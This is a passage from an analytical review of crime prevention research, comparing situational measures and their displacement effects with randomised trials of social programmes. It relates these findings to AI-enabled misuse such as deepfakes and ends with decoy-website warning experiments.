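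International figures show a similar delay. *Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a Home Office study of seven countries, estimated that immobilisers took eight to 14 years to reach half of all vehicles. Vehicle thefts rose by 9% in both Sweden and Australia in the five years before that point, then fell by 39% in Sweden and 46% in Australia in the five years after it. Thefts fell by at least 34% in all seven countries during that second period.

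Immobilisers worked best against the thefts that casual offenders were most likely to commit. Van Ours and Vollaard's coefficients imply that theft fell by about half for the two cheapest classes of car, but by only 15% to 29% for more expensive classes, and the smallest of these effects could be due to chance. Police investigators thought that joyriders and people who wanted a lift home gave up more readily than professionals who stole cars to sell. Some professionals took keys from homes and restaurants, or loaded the car onto a truck. About ten years after immobilisers appeared, thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. Morgan and colleagues add that some offenders turned to burglary and robbery to get keys, which can do more harm than stealing a parked car.

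An immobiliser cost about €50, and manufacturers had to fit 34 cars to prevent one theft, so each prevented theft cost about €1,700. That is about a quarter of what a vehicle theft costs society, which one estimate cited by van Ours and Vollaard puts at about €6,600.

In the United States, only 26% of Hyundai and Kia's 2015 model lines had immobilisers as standard, compared with 96% for other manufacturers. Thefts of the two makes climbed from 2021, partly because people posted videos on social media showing how to steal them. In February 2023 the companies began to offer a software update that lets the car start only with a key in the ignition. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), insurance claims for theft were 46% lower for updated cars than for similar cars without the update. But vandalism claims were 50% higher,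 possibly because thieves broke into cars and then could not start them. Owners who got the update may also have been more careful in other ways, which would make the update look more effective than it was.

### The security hypothesis

From the early to mid-1990s, crime fell in most industrialised countries. *The Crime Drop and the Security Hypothesis* (Farrell, Tseloni and Mailley, 2011) proposed that more and better security was a main cause. On this account, immobilisers and central locking reduced car theft, which may then have reduced other crimes, including violence. One possible link is that many young men began their criminal careers by stealing cars.

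Farrell, Tseloni and Tilley (2011), in *The effectiveness of vehicle security devices*, calculated that cars with central locking and an immobiliser were up to 25 times less likely to be stolen than cars without security. But cars with better security also tend to be newer, and a car's age affects its risk of theft. Van Ours and Vollaard also object that drivers often don't know whether their car has an immobiliser. In a British crime survey, drivers reported having one in 46% of cars in 2006–07, when the share should have been at least 70%.

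Timing is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. Vehicle crime in England and Wales peaked in 1993, when fewer than 5% of vehicles had an electronic immobiliser. Thefts of cars without security also fell, as did burglary. Morgan and colleagues attribute between a quarter and a half of the fall in vehicle thefts to immobilisers, though they call the estimate exploratory. Farrell and Brown (2015) reply that the growth in thefts had begun to slow in 1987, as one would expect if security spread gradually through the fleet. Central locking and alarms were spreading by then, but thefts still rose sharply in the early 1990s.

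There is strong evidence that immobilisers reduced car theft, but much weaker evidence that they caused crime as a whole to start falling. Morgan and colleagues found no clear national example in which security against one type of crime also reduced others. Young people also began to take fewer risks of other kinds over the same decades, so Morgan and colleagues want governments to keep programmes proven to prevent criminal careers.

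Security measures can change a national crime trend quickly if they reach most targets at once. In September 2013 Apple released an operating system with an activation lock, which makes a stolen iPhone harder to reuse. Almost 80% of iPhones had the new system within three months. Thefts from the person in England and Wales had risen by 7% in the year before the release and fell by 24% in the year after it. There was no comparison group, but the timing is consistent with the lock having reduced thefts.

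### Lights, cameras, gates and houses

Randomised trials are rarer for changes to physical settings than for social programmes. In one trial of a physical change, New York City placed temporary street lights at randomly chosen public housing developments from March to August 2016. Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2019) found in *Reducing Crime Through Environmental Design* that the lights reduced serious outdoor crime at night by at least 36%, after allowing for crime that might have moved nearby. Arrests also fell, so the researchers infer that the lights deterred offenders rather than only helping police catch them.

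The effect on serious crime overall was much smaller. *Bright Lights, Fewer Serious Crimes in New York City Projects*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, reports that only about 11% of serious crimes in public housing happen outdoors at night. A 36% fall in those crimes reduces the total by about 4%. Six months is also too short to show whether offenders would have got used to the lights.

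Older studies of lighting mostly compared improved areas with similar areas nearby. The Scottish Government's *What Works to Reduce Crime?* cites a review of 13 such evaluations by Brandon Welsh and David Farrington, which found that crime was 21% lower in the areas with better lighting. The effect was clearer for property crime than for violence. Lighting may also work partly through social prevention. In Dudley, in the English Midlands, the new lights encouraged a tenants' association to apply successfully for £10 million for further improvements. If residents who take more pride in a street also watch over it more closely, some of the fall in crime is due to their behavior rather than to offenders being easier to see.

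Closed-circuit television (CCTV) has a weaker record. A review of 44 evaluations found a "modest but significant" effect on crime, which was strongest in car parks. The New Zealand ministry reports that CCTV cuts vehicle crime in car parks by about half but has no effect on violence in public places. Any deterrent effect tends to fade, and most of the convicted offenders researchers asked said that cameras did not worry them.

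The ministry's own table of effects converts results to a common scale that assumes half of untreated offenders would reoffend. All these measures look weak on that scale, with reductions of 4% for CCTV, 6% for lighting and 13% for alley gates. A 15.5% fall in burglary after earlier victims received better locks counts as only 4%, so the table's figures are not directly comparable with the 21% for lighting.

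Alley gates close off the passages that burglars use to reach the back doors of terraced houses. The ministry's figure for these gates comes from six studies published between 2002 and 2011. In one British evaluation, Kate Bowers, Shane Johnson and Alex Hirschfield also checked how burglars got in. After the gates went up, burglars used the front of the house more often, although this shift took some time to appear. Burglary as a whole still fell substantially, so most of the reduction remained despite the shift.

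Secured by Design, a British standard for new and refurbished housing, combines strong doors and windows with few entrances and clear views of the street. Rachel Armitage compared 25 estates built to the standard with 25 matched estates. Offenders had targeted 37% of homes on the Secured by Design estates at least once, compared with 44% on the matched estates, which had almost twice as many burglaries. The standard added about £440 to the cost of a new house, while a burglary cost its victim about £2,300, so it would pay for itself if it prevented one burglary for every five houses.

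In Glasgow, housebreaking fell by 61% in homes that were brought up to the standard and by 17% in a comparison area. If housebreaking in the treated homes would otherwise also have fallen by 17%, the standard reduced it by about 53%. Armitage and a colleague returned to the English estates in 2007 and found that their advantage had lasted. Neither study assigned housing at random, so differences between residents or landlords may explain part of the result.

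When a project combines several measures, it is hard to tell which of them worked. The Kirkholt project, on an English housing estate with a burglary rate more than double the national average, removed coin-fed fuel meters, improved locks and organised small groups of neighbours to watch each other's homes. From the second year, it added group work for offenders on probation, a credit union and activities for schoolchildren. Burglary had fallen by 72% by the final year. Both the situational and the social measures may have contributed, although burglary had already fallen sharply before the social measures began.

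### Coal gas and motorcycle helmets

The figures given earlier for suicides during Britain's change to non-toxic gas allow a rough estimate of how many people switched methods. For every 100 suicides at the start, about 50 involved domestic gas. By the end the total had fallen to 65, almost none of them by gas, so suicides by other methods had risen from about 50 to 65. If nothing else had changed, about 30% of the people who would have used gas killed themselves in another way.

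But doctors' treatment of both depression and poisoning improved over the same years, and the whole country converted in that period, which left no untreated group for comparison. The calculation therefore understates how many people switched if suicide would have fallen anyway, and overstates it if suicide would have risen.

Another objection is that the figures count deaths, not attempts. Coal gas was very lethal, and a person who took pills instead might survive. Some of the fall in deaths could therefore have come from people who switched to a less deadly method. That would still be a large benefit, but weaker evidence that people gave up attempting suicide.

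Gas was also unusually convenient because almost every kitchen had it and nobody needed to buy or learn anything. Few criminal tools are as easy to obtain, although a free phone app comes close.

When West Germany began enforcing a motorcycle helmet law, a thief who rode away without a helmet became easy to spot. Morgan and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Pat Mayhew and others, which found about 100,000 fewer motorcycle thefts within six years. Thefts also dropped in England and Wales after a similar law. Some German thieves may have switched to cars or bicycles, but not enough to offset the drop. Legislators wanted to prevent head injuries, so the enthusiasm of people trying to prevent theft can't explain the result.

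### How often crime moves

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures with some evidence on displacement. Many covered more than one kind of displacement, which gave 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. The 26% is therefore the share of results judged consistent with displacement. It is not the share of crimes that moved, or the share of studies that found displacement, which is how Morgan and colleagues describe it. A result counts the same whether one in ten burglaries moved or nine in ten did.

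The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down 572 of the observations by type.

| Crime moved to another | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of crime | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

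Displacement and diffusion are about equally common overall only because of the results for places. In the other four rows combined, displacement appeared in 84 of 300 observations (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). Evaluators may have looked for these less obvious shifts mainly where they expected them, which would raise the displacement figure. Even so, the claim that benefits spread as often as crime moves holds for neighbouring streets but not for offenders who change their target or method.

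Guerette and Bowers also examined 13 studies that had enough data to compare the fall in crime with any increase nearby. When crime moved, the increase was usually smaller than the fall, so the measure still had a net benefit. Earlier reviews reached similar conclusions. John Eck found substantial displacement in only three of 33 studies in 1993. A year later, René Hesseling found no displacement in 22 of 55 studies, and in the other 33 displacement never cancelled the whole benefit.

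Later reviews agree, but they add less independent evidence than their number suggests because some of the same studies appear in several of them. Johnson, Guerette and Bowers updated the review of situational measures in 2012 and found much the same result. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) combined 16 studies of police work and found diffusion at least as likely as displacement. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep, Weisburd and colleagues, 2014) found little displacement from measures that covered larger areas. Police patrols, however, are not the same as locks or lights, and the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, gives both policing reviews a "low" confidence rating.

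Interviews with offenders help to explain why displacement is limited. When Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright asked burglars in the 1980s what they did after something stopped them, 43% said they would look for another opportunity. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. Eck's idea of "familiarity decay" is that offenders are less likely to move to alternatives further from the places they know. A new area takes time to learn, and other criminals may already control it.

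Weisburd and his co-authors designed a study in Jersey City to look for displacement from drug and prostitution markets that the police had targeted. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary, crime did not shift to the surrounding areas, and the benefits spread there. Sellers told the researchers that they would not work elsewhere, partly because of the risk from people who already controlled those areas.

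### The weighted displacement quotient

To measure how much crime has moved, evaluators often use a formula that Bowers and Johnson (2003) proposed in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*. It compares three areas: the target area (*A*), a buffer zone next to it where displaced crime would probably go (*B*), and a control area that shows the general trend (*C*). With 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after it,

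**weighted displacement quotient** = (*B*₁/*C*₁ − *B*₀/*C*₀) ÷ (*A*₁/*C*₁ − *A*₀/*C*₀)

Suppose crimes fall from 100 to 60 in the target area and rise from 50 to 60 in the buffer zone, while the control area stays at 200. The numerator of the formula is 60/200 − 50/200 = 0.05, and the denominator is 60/200 − 100/200 = −0.20. The quotient is −0.25, which means that the increase in the buffer zone offset a quarter of the reduction in the target area. The intervention prevented 40 crimes in the target area and 30 overall.

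A quotient of −1 means displacement cancelled the whole gain, and anything lower means the measure made matters worse. A positive quotient indicates diffusion of benefits. The formula makes sense only if crime fell in the target area, because otherwise the measure had nothing to displace.

The crime trend in the control area can change the result. If crime there had risen from 200 to 240, the buffer zone's increase of a fifth would match the general trend and the quotient would be zero. The buffer zone's increase from 50 to 60 could also easily be due to chance, because the difference between those counts has a standard error of about 10.5 if crimes occur independently. Ratcliffe and Breen's *Crime Diffusion and Displacement* therefore adds significance tests to the quotient.

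Evaluators also have to decide where displaced crime might go. Ratcliffe and Breen warn against drawing a ring of fixed width around the target, because a river, a busy road or a rival gang's territory may keep offenders out of part of it. Evaluators can miss real displacement if the zone they measure is too small, or if it is so large that unrelated crime hides the effect.

### Shifts that evaluators can miss

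Displacement is hard to measure even when places are randomly assigned to treatment. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated places comparable, but not necessarily the streets around them. Follow-up is also often short, so a study may end before offenders have adapted. Burglars faced with alley gates took time to change their method, and car thieves took about ten years to defeat immobilisers electronically.

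Crime also sometimes appears to fall before a measure starts. The New Zealand ministry cites a review of 52 evaluations that found this in 42% of cases. Supporters call this an "anticipatory benefit", because publicity may have persuaded offenders that cameras or patrols were already there. But crime may equally have been falling anyway, especially if officials chose the site after an unusually bad year.

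Many of the evaluators have a stake in the results. Bowers co-wrote three of the main displacement reviews and helped to invent the quotient, and Farrell and his colleagues proposed the security hypothesis and produced much of the evidence for it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing tells police officers that knowing the research will help them "justify [their] efforts to potential critics". These interests are a reason to give more weight to trials and natural experiments than to the count of successful projects. They don't make the findings wrong, and the Home Office's more sceptical study confirmed that immobilisers worked.

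The most serious gap in the evidence is about offenders who switch to another crime or method. An evaluator can count burglaries on the next street from the same police records, but those records may not show that a burglar has turned to internet fraud. Only 49 of Guerette and Bowers's observations concerned changes of method, and most of those evaluations could not measure such changes reliably.

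This gap matters most for software, where blocked users can easily change tools and familiarity decay should restrain them much less than it restrains burglars. Low displacement rates in studies of streets don't show that few people will switch AI systems. Studies of deepfake forums are more relevant to that question.

An AI company also cannot calculate the quotient from its own records. It can count the misuse it detects on its own system, which corresponds to the target area. The buffer zone consists of competitors' systems, specialist apps and open-weight models on private computers, none of which the company can observe. If detected misuse fell from 100 cases to 60, the company would not know whether the people behind the other 40 cases had given up or switched to another tool.

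## Trials of programmes that change offenders' motives and norms

Social programmes are easier to test by random assignment than locks, lights and cameras. A programme with more applicants than places can choose participants by lottery, but few governments would assign car immobilisers at random. Some trials of preschools, therapy and summer jobs have found large falls in offending. But the most famous trials were small, and a few programmes left their participants worse off.

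### Nurse visits in Elmira

Between 1978 and 1980, the psychologist David Olds and his colleagues enrolled 400 women around Elmira, New York, who were expecting their first child. Most were poor or unmarried, and almost half were teenagers. The researchers chose some of them at random for visits from a nurse, who came about nine times during pregnancy and 23 times between the birth and the child's second birthday. The nurse gave advice on health and childcare and helped the mother plan her own life. Control families received ordinary clinic care.

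*Long-term effects of nurse home visitation on children's criminal and antisocial behavior* (Olds, Henderson and colleagues, 1998) reports a follow-up of 315 of the children at age 15. Among children whose mothers had been both unmarried and poor, the visited group reported 20 arrests per 100, against 45 in the comparison group, and 9 convictions and probation violations per 100, against 47. These effects appeared mainly in this higher-risk group, and the visits had no effect on several other behavioural problems. HomVEE, the US government's review of home-visiting research, gives the study its high rating for design.

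By age 19, the benefit seemed to depend on the child's sex. Eckenrode, Campa, Luckey and colleagues (2010), in *Long-Term Effects of Prenatal and Infancy Nurse Home Visitation*, found that 10% of visited girls had been arrested, compared with 30% of girls in the comparison group. Among boys, the figures were 46% and 47%.

The evidence summary from Arnold Ventures, an American foundation that grades social programmes, combines the sexes and reports arrests for 21% of visited youths and 37% of controls. Those percentages equal the geometric means of the girls' and boys' figures, which suggests they come from a model that averages on a logarithmic scale. Such an average gives the large proportional fall among girls as much weight as the lack of change among boys, even though boys had many more arrests. With equal numbers of boys and girls, the simple averages would be 28% and 39%, and visited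 youths would have had about 22% fewer arrests than controls, not the 57% fewer given in the summary.

Later trials do not clearly confirm the effect on crime. Olds and his colleagues repeated the experiment in Memphis with 743 mostly Black women. *Criminal Legal System Experiences Among Families Receiving Home Visiting Services* (Shlafer, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) reports that the visited and control children had similar numbers of arrests at age 18. Visited girls had somewhat fewer convictions, though the difference could be due to chance. The programme's own organisation, Nurse-Family Partnership, reports no other benefit for the behavioural health of the Memphis children.

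Shlafer and colleagues also describe a trial that combined home visits with a childcare centre. Boys in the treated group had 57% lower odds of arrest by age 18, while girls showed no effect, the reverse of the Elmira result. Some programmes may work better for boys and others for girls, but the difference between the trials may also be partly due to chance.

Most of the strong evidence for the Nurse-Family Partnership comes from Olds's team, which developed it. *Nurse-Family Partnership*, an entry in Blueprints for Healthy Youth Development, an American register of tested programmes, lists 15 studies. Three meet the register's standards, and Olds's team ran all three. Robling and colleagues tested an English version with 1,645 teenage mothers in 2016 and found no benefit on their main outcomes, which included smoking in pregnancy and birth weight. English mothers already had free health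 care and visits from public health nurses, so the programme had less to add.

A larger American trial tested four home-visiting programmes as local agencies ran them in the 2010s. *Beyond the Early Years* (Portilla, Faucetta and colleagues, 2025) reports benefits on six of eight groups of outcomes five to seven years after families enrolled, mainly for mothers and family life. *Home visiting* (Cohen, 2025) calls the effects negligible. Both descriptions can be right, because a statistical test can detect a benefit too small to matter much. The children were also far too young for researchers to measure crime. Researchers in Germany are following up a trial of 755 women, and the outcomes include criminal records. Their *Follow-up study on the long-term effectiveness of the home-visiting program “ProKind”* will be the first in Europe to measure effects in adolescence.

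### Perry Preschool

The Perry Preschool Project ran in Ypsilanti, Michigan, from 1962 to 1967. Its 123 participants were poor Black children with low IQ scores, of whom 58 attended the preschool and 65 did not. Most of the 58 went for two school years. They spent two and a half hours there each weekday, and a teacher visited each family every week.

*The High/Scope Perry Preschool Project* (Parks, 2000) reports that by age 27, the preschool group averaged 1.8 adult arrests per person and the control group 4.0. Frequent offenders accounted for much of the gap. About 23 people in the control group (35%) had five or more arrests, compared with about four (7%) in the preschool group. The result would look quite different if chance had placed a few of those people in the other group.

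The random assignment was also imperfect, and nobody recorded its exact rules. Staff split each year's children into two groups by IQ rank, swapped some of them to balance the groups, and tossed a coin to decide which group would attend. They then moved some children of working mothers into the control group because they could not arrange home visits for all of them.

Heckman and Karapakula (2019), in *The Perry Preschoolers at Late Midlife*, tested whether the results held under the least favourable version of those rules that fits the surviving records. By age 50, the preschool group averaged 0.15 convictions for violent misdemeanours, against 0.72 among controls, and this difference was significant under the strict tests. For violent felonies, the averages were 0.21 and 0.64, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level. At age 40, the felony result was significant under ordinary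 tests but not under the stricter ones.

Reviewers weigh these problems differently. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions register rates Perry "Effective", while Arnold Ventures (2021) places it in a "suggestive" tier. The preschool cost about $21,800 per child in 2017 prices. One analysis that Parks cites found a return of $7.16 for every dollar, but 65% of that was savings to crime victims. The economic case therefore depends heavily on arrests among a small number of people.

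Other preschools have had mixed results. In North Carolina, the Abecedarian project randomly assigned 111 infants to full-day care or a control group and found no significant difference in arrests by age 19. Children at Chicago's Child-Parent Centers had fewer juvenile arrests than similar children elsewhere, but the children had not been assigned at random. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022) followed 2,990 children whose families had applied for Tennessee's public pre-kindergarten, which offered places at random. By sixth grade, the children who had attended had lower test scores and more disciplinary offences than the controls.

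A state programme may be worse than a model preschool with highly trained teachers. Children in control groups also have better alternatives now. Heckman and Karapakula note that the Perry control children had no substitute such as Head Start, the federal preschool programme, while many of today's controls attend something similar. Perry is good evidence that an intensive programme can reduce crime for decades among very disadvantaged children, but not that ordinary preschools will do the same.

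### Therapy and jobs for adolescents and adults

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people to notice the thoughts that lead them into trouble and to respond differently. Becoming a Man, a programme in Chicago schools, uses some of its methods in weekly groups for teenage boys. In one exercise, a boy has 30 seconds to get a ball out of his partner's fist. Most boys use force. The group leader then asks why nobody asked for the ball, and the partner often says he would have handed it over.

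*Thinking, Fast and Slow?* (Heller, Shah and colleagues, 2017) reports two trials of the programme, with 2,740 boys in the first and 2,064 in the second. Participation reduced total arrests by 28% to 35% and arrests for violent crime by 45% to 50% while the programme ran. Only about half of the boys offered the programme took part, so the effect of offering it was roughly half as large. In the first trial, the fall in arrests did not last beyond the programme year, although more of the boys later graduated. In a third trial, similar sessions at a juvenile detention centre reduced returns to the centre by 21%.

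The researchers think the programme works by getting boys to slow down rather than by changing their values. That would help most with fights and other impulsive acts. It might also stop a student who is about to post a fake nude picture in anger, but it would probably do less to stop an extortionist, who has already thought about what he is doing.

Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan (2017) worked with 999 men in Monrovia, Liberia, many of whom lived by theft or drug dealing. They randomly offered the men eight weeks of group CBT, a $200 grant, both or neither. The therapy aimed to improve self-control and to help the men see themselves as ordinary members of society. The men practised by getting haircuts and visiting shops and banks. Therapy alone and cash alone each reduced crime at first, but the effects faded within a year. Among men who had therapy and then cash, the reduction lasted.

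Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues (2023) interviewed the men again after ten years. Antisocial behaviour, such as stealing and selling drugs, was still about half as common among men who had received both therapy and the grant as in the control group. The grant had raised their incomes for only a few months, so the researchers suspect that it gave them time to practise a new way of life before they needed money again. The men reported their own behaviour, and those who had learned to disapprove of crime may have admitted to less of it. Even so, this is the best evidence that a short programme can change adult offenders for years.

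A similar combination had less certain results in Chicago. READI offered 18 months of paid work with CBT to men at very high risk of shooting someone or being shot. In a trial of 2,456 men, Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2024) found no significant change in their main measure of serious violence. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, but that fall could have been due to chance after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Serious violence is rare even in this group, which makes a real effect hard to detect.

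Small trials probably exaggerate how much therapy in prison reduces reoffending. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2021) combined 29 randomised trials of psychological treatment for prisoners, with 9,443 participants, and found 28% lower odds of reoffending. When they left out the smaller studies, the reduction shrank to 13% and was no longer statistically significant. This pattern often appears when researchers publish small trials only if the results are good.

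Summer jobs have a more consistent record. In 2012, Chicago held a lottery among 1,634 students from 13 schools in violent neighbourhoods and offered the winners eight weeks of part-time work at the minimum wage. Heller (2014), in *Summer jobs reduce violence among disadvantaged youth*, found that students offered jobs had 43% fewer arrests for violent crime over 16 months than those who were not. Most of the reduction came after the jobs had ended, so the programme did more than keep young people busy.

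Davis and Heller (2020) studied two groups of Chicago applicants and again found far fewer arrests for violence, but arrests for property crime, if anything, rose over the next two to three years. Fraud committed with AI rarely resembles street violence, so the results for violence may not apply to it.

New York's lotteries for summer jobs were much larger, with almost 300,000 applicants between 2005 and 2008. Gelber, Isen and Kessler (2016) found that a summer job slightly reduced the chance of going to prison or dying young. Heller (2022) added new trials in Chicago and Philadelphia and found that arrests and other contact with the justice system still fell by a large proportion as programmes grew and changed providers. Similar results in several cities are a stronger reason for confidence than one very large effect in a small trial.

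### Programmes that did harm

In 1939, the physician Richard Cabot launched the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in Massachusetts to prevent delinquency. Staff matched 506 boys in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help. For about five years, counsellors visited the treated boys and their families, arranged tutoring and medical care, and sent many of the boys to summer camps.

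Joan McCord (1978), in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects*, found that about as many treated men as controls had criminal records. Among those with a record, 78% of the treated men had committed more than one crime, compared with 67% of the controls. Treated men also did worse on several measures of health and work. Yet about two-thirds of the treated men she heard from said the programme had helped them.

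McCord later reported that the harm was greatest among boys who had gone to summer camp more than once, where they may have won one another's approval by boasting about breaking rules. She examined many outcomes, so some of the harm she found may have been due to chance. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) traced the participants into old age and found no difference in mortality. The trial is strong evidence that five years of kindness and attention did not prevent crime, though it is weak evidence for any particular explanation of how help goes wrong.

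Scared Straight programmes take young people to prisons, where inmates describe life inside, often shouting at them. Petrosino and colleagues (2013) reviewed nine randomised trials with almost 1,000 young people. In the seven trials they could combine, participants had about 1.7 times the control group's odds of later offending. If 30% of the control group offended, that would mean about 42% of participants did. Several trials found harm, so one badly run visit can't explain the result.

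Neither programme's staff could have discovered the problem by watching participants, because most boys who visit a prison do not go on to commit serious crimes, and grateful participants look like successes to the people who helped them. The comparison with untreated boys showed that participants would have done as well or better without the programme. Lessons about AI misuse need to be tested against a comparison group too, because a school assembly on undressing apps might put some students off but also tells others that the apps exist.

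### Why evidence on communities is weaker

Programmes that try to change the norms of a whole neighbourhood are harder to test than programmes for individuals or families. A researcher can assign hundreds of people to therapy individually, but a neighbourhood campaign reaches everyone who lives there. The researcher therefore has to assign whole neighbourhoods, and few trials can include many of them.

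More residents do not solve the problem, because neighbours resemble one another. If each of several communities contributes *m* people and *ρ* measures how alike people in one community are, then

**effective sample size** = number of people ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

The trial of Communities That Care, an American programme in which local coalitions choose tested prevention programmes for their town, included 4,407 students in 24 towns, or about 184 per town. If the correlation between students in the same town (*ρ*) is assumed to be 0.02, the trial has the statistical power of about 950 independent students, or about 430 if *ρ* is 0.05.

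Hawkins and colleagues (2014) found that students in the programme's towns were 18% more likely than students in the comparison towns to have avoided all delinquency by the end of secondary school. But the two groups did not differ in how many had offended during the past year. This suggests that the programme kept some students from ever offending, but had little effect on those who were offending at 18. The towns also used school and family programmes, so the trial cannot separate the effect of changed community norms from the effects of those programmes on individuals.

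Campaigns against gun violence try to change norms more directly. Cure Violence employs local people, often former gang members, to mediate disputes and persuade others that shooting is unacceptable. Butts and colleagues (2015) reviewed evaluations from several American cities, none of which used random assignment, and found mixed results. In Pittsburgh, Wilson and Chermak (2011) found that a similar programme had no effect on homicide and that assaults rose in the areas it served. Cities usually choose their worst neighbourhoods for such programmes, so it is hard to find similar neighbourhoods to compare them with.

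Schools are easier to randomise because each has a clear membership and keeps its own records. Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2016) studied 56 New Jersey middle schools with 24,191 students and randomly chose half the schools for a campaign against bullying and other conflict. In each of these schools, a small group of randomly chosen students took a public stand against such behaviour, for instance with posters with their names on them. Disciplinary reports of conflict fell by 30% over the year. The effect was larger where the group happened to include more students whom others paid attention to.

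This trial is the closest of these trials to the case of a student who wants a fake nude picture to make his friends laugh, because it changed what classmates seemed to approve of. The trial lasted only a year, and disciplinary reports miss what students do to one another in private messages.

### Comparing the two literatures

Weisburd, Farrington and colleagues (2017), in *What Works in Crime Prevention and Rehabilitation*, assessed 118 systematic reviews in seven areas, including developmental, community and situational prevention. They concluded that every area has some programmes that work and that criminologists should abandon the idea that "nothing works". They also found that many areas had few randomised evaluations. The assessment does not show which model is better, because the reviews measured different things.

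*Crime place policy and politics* (2024), a newer assessment, examined 17 systematic reviews of place-based measures. Most measures reduced crime, usually by a modest to moderate amount, without moving much of it to nearby areas. Measures that involved police generally had larger effects than situational prevention or physical improvements to a neighbourhood. The assessment has no comparable results for therapy or preschool.

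| | Situational evaluations | Trials of social programmes |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers count | Crimes at a place or against a type of target | Arrests, convictions or admitted offences per person |
| Usual comparison | Similar places, or earlier periods | People whom chance left out of the programme |
| Usual follow-up | Months to a few years | One year to several decades |
| Crimes included | Often one type | Often many types together |
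| What they can miss | Offenders who change method or crime | Crimes that participants hide, and other people who offend instead |

A percentage fall in offending among a programme's participants can't be compared directly with a percentage fall in crime across a place. Suppose a neighbourhood has 1,000 crimes a year, and a programme enrols young men who commit 60 of them. If the programme halves their offending, it prevents 30 crimes a year, or 3% of the total. Better street lights that cut all crime there by 6% would prevent 60, twice as many. But if the programme's effect lasts ten years and the lights' effect lasts only two, the programme prevents more crimes overall.

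Standardised effect sizes, which reviewers use to put different studies on one scale, do not solve this. A common one, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, which describes how much individual people or places vary. If the standard deviation is 50, a measure that cuts crime by 20%, from 50 incidents per street to 40, has a *d* of 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. If the streets are more alike and the standard deviation is 10, the same 20% cut has a *d* of 1.0, which they call large.

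Braga and Weisburd (2020) raised this problem for hot spots policing, which concentrates patrols on small areas with a lot of crime. An earlier review had reported a "small" average *d*, and they questioned what that label should mean for policy. *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, 2024), an updated review of 59 tests, therefore uses new measures of effect. Converting arrests to crimes adds more uncertainty. One cost-benefit analysis of Perry assumed three to 14 crimes per arrest, depending on the offence.

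Money might be a better common scale, although few studies report monetary figures. Immobilisers cost about €1,700 per car theft prevented. Blueprints cites an estimate that nurse visits cost $14,459 per family and return $21,379, with a 65% chance that the benefits exceed the costs. That return includes gains in health and other areas as well as crime, so the estimate doesn't give a cost per crime prevented.

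Situational prevention has better evidence for reducing one specific crime quickly. New York's lights reduced night-time outdoor crime within six months, and immobilisers cut theft of the cars fitted with them as soon as those cars left the factory. Social prevention isn't always slow, since Becoming a Man and summer jobs also worked within about a year. But their reliable effect was on violence in general, so a city could not expect summer jobs to stop a sudden rise in thefts of one make of car.

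Social prevention has better evidence for lasting change in people, mainly because situational studies rarely follow individuals. Perry and the Liberian trial found effects after many years, though both rely on small samples or on offenders' own reports. Neither Elmira's results for boys nor the follow-up of Becoming a Man supports a general claim that such change lasts. Situational measures can also have lasting effects without changing anyone, as they did on the secure English housing estates, but the protection stays with the building or car.

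Social prevention has also been studied with better designs overall. Thirteen of the 22 quantitative studies in Shlafer and colleagues' review of home visiting were randomised trials, while most studies of street lighting and cameras compared areas that officials had chosen. Weisburd, Lum and Petrosino (2001) found that criminal justice studies with weaker designs tend to report more favourable results. Weisburd told The Trace (2016) that focused deterrence, which threatens known offenders with swift punishment and offers them help, appeared to have very strong effects but had not been tested in randomised experiments.

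However, random assignment is only one mark of a good study. For estimating the effect of a specific measure, the Dutch comparison of cars with and without immobilisers is more convincing than a trial that assigned 123 children by a lottery whose rules were not recorded.

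## Experiments with warning messages shown to online offenders

Researchers can compare the two models more fairly with warning messages than with locks and therapy, because they can randomly assign different wordings to similar people and count the same response in every group.

A warning can work in at least four ways. Telling people that the police can trace them raises the perceived risk. Stating the law removes the excuse of not knowing it, and describing the victims appeals to conscience. Linking to a counselling service offers help to change, and is the closest of the four to social prevention. Any message also interrupts the person, which adds friction regardless of the wording. To measure the effect of the wording alone, researchers need a comparison group that sees a neutral message, and most of these experiments had none.

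### Decoy websites

Jeremy Prichard, a professor of criminal law at the University of Tasmania, and his colleagues built a decoy website, or "honeypot", and used it to test warnings about legal pornography that resembles child sexual abuse material, because researchers cannot offer people the real material. CrimeSolutions describes how the decoy worked.

The researchers set up GetFit, a working bodybuilding site with articles on diet and muscle, and advertised it on social media to young Australian men. On its pages they placed fake advertisements for a pornography site called Just Barely Legal. The system randomly assigned each man who clicked on one either to a control group, which went straight to the site's entrance page, or to a group that first saw a full-screen warning. The entrance page let visitors choose "enter" or "exit". Those who chose "enter" waited five seconds and then read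 that the site was down for maintenance. The researchers counted the men who tried to enter, excluding bots and repeat visits from the same internet address. The men did not know they were taking part in an experiment.

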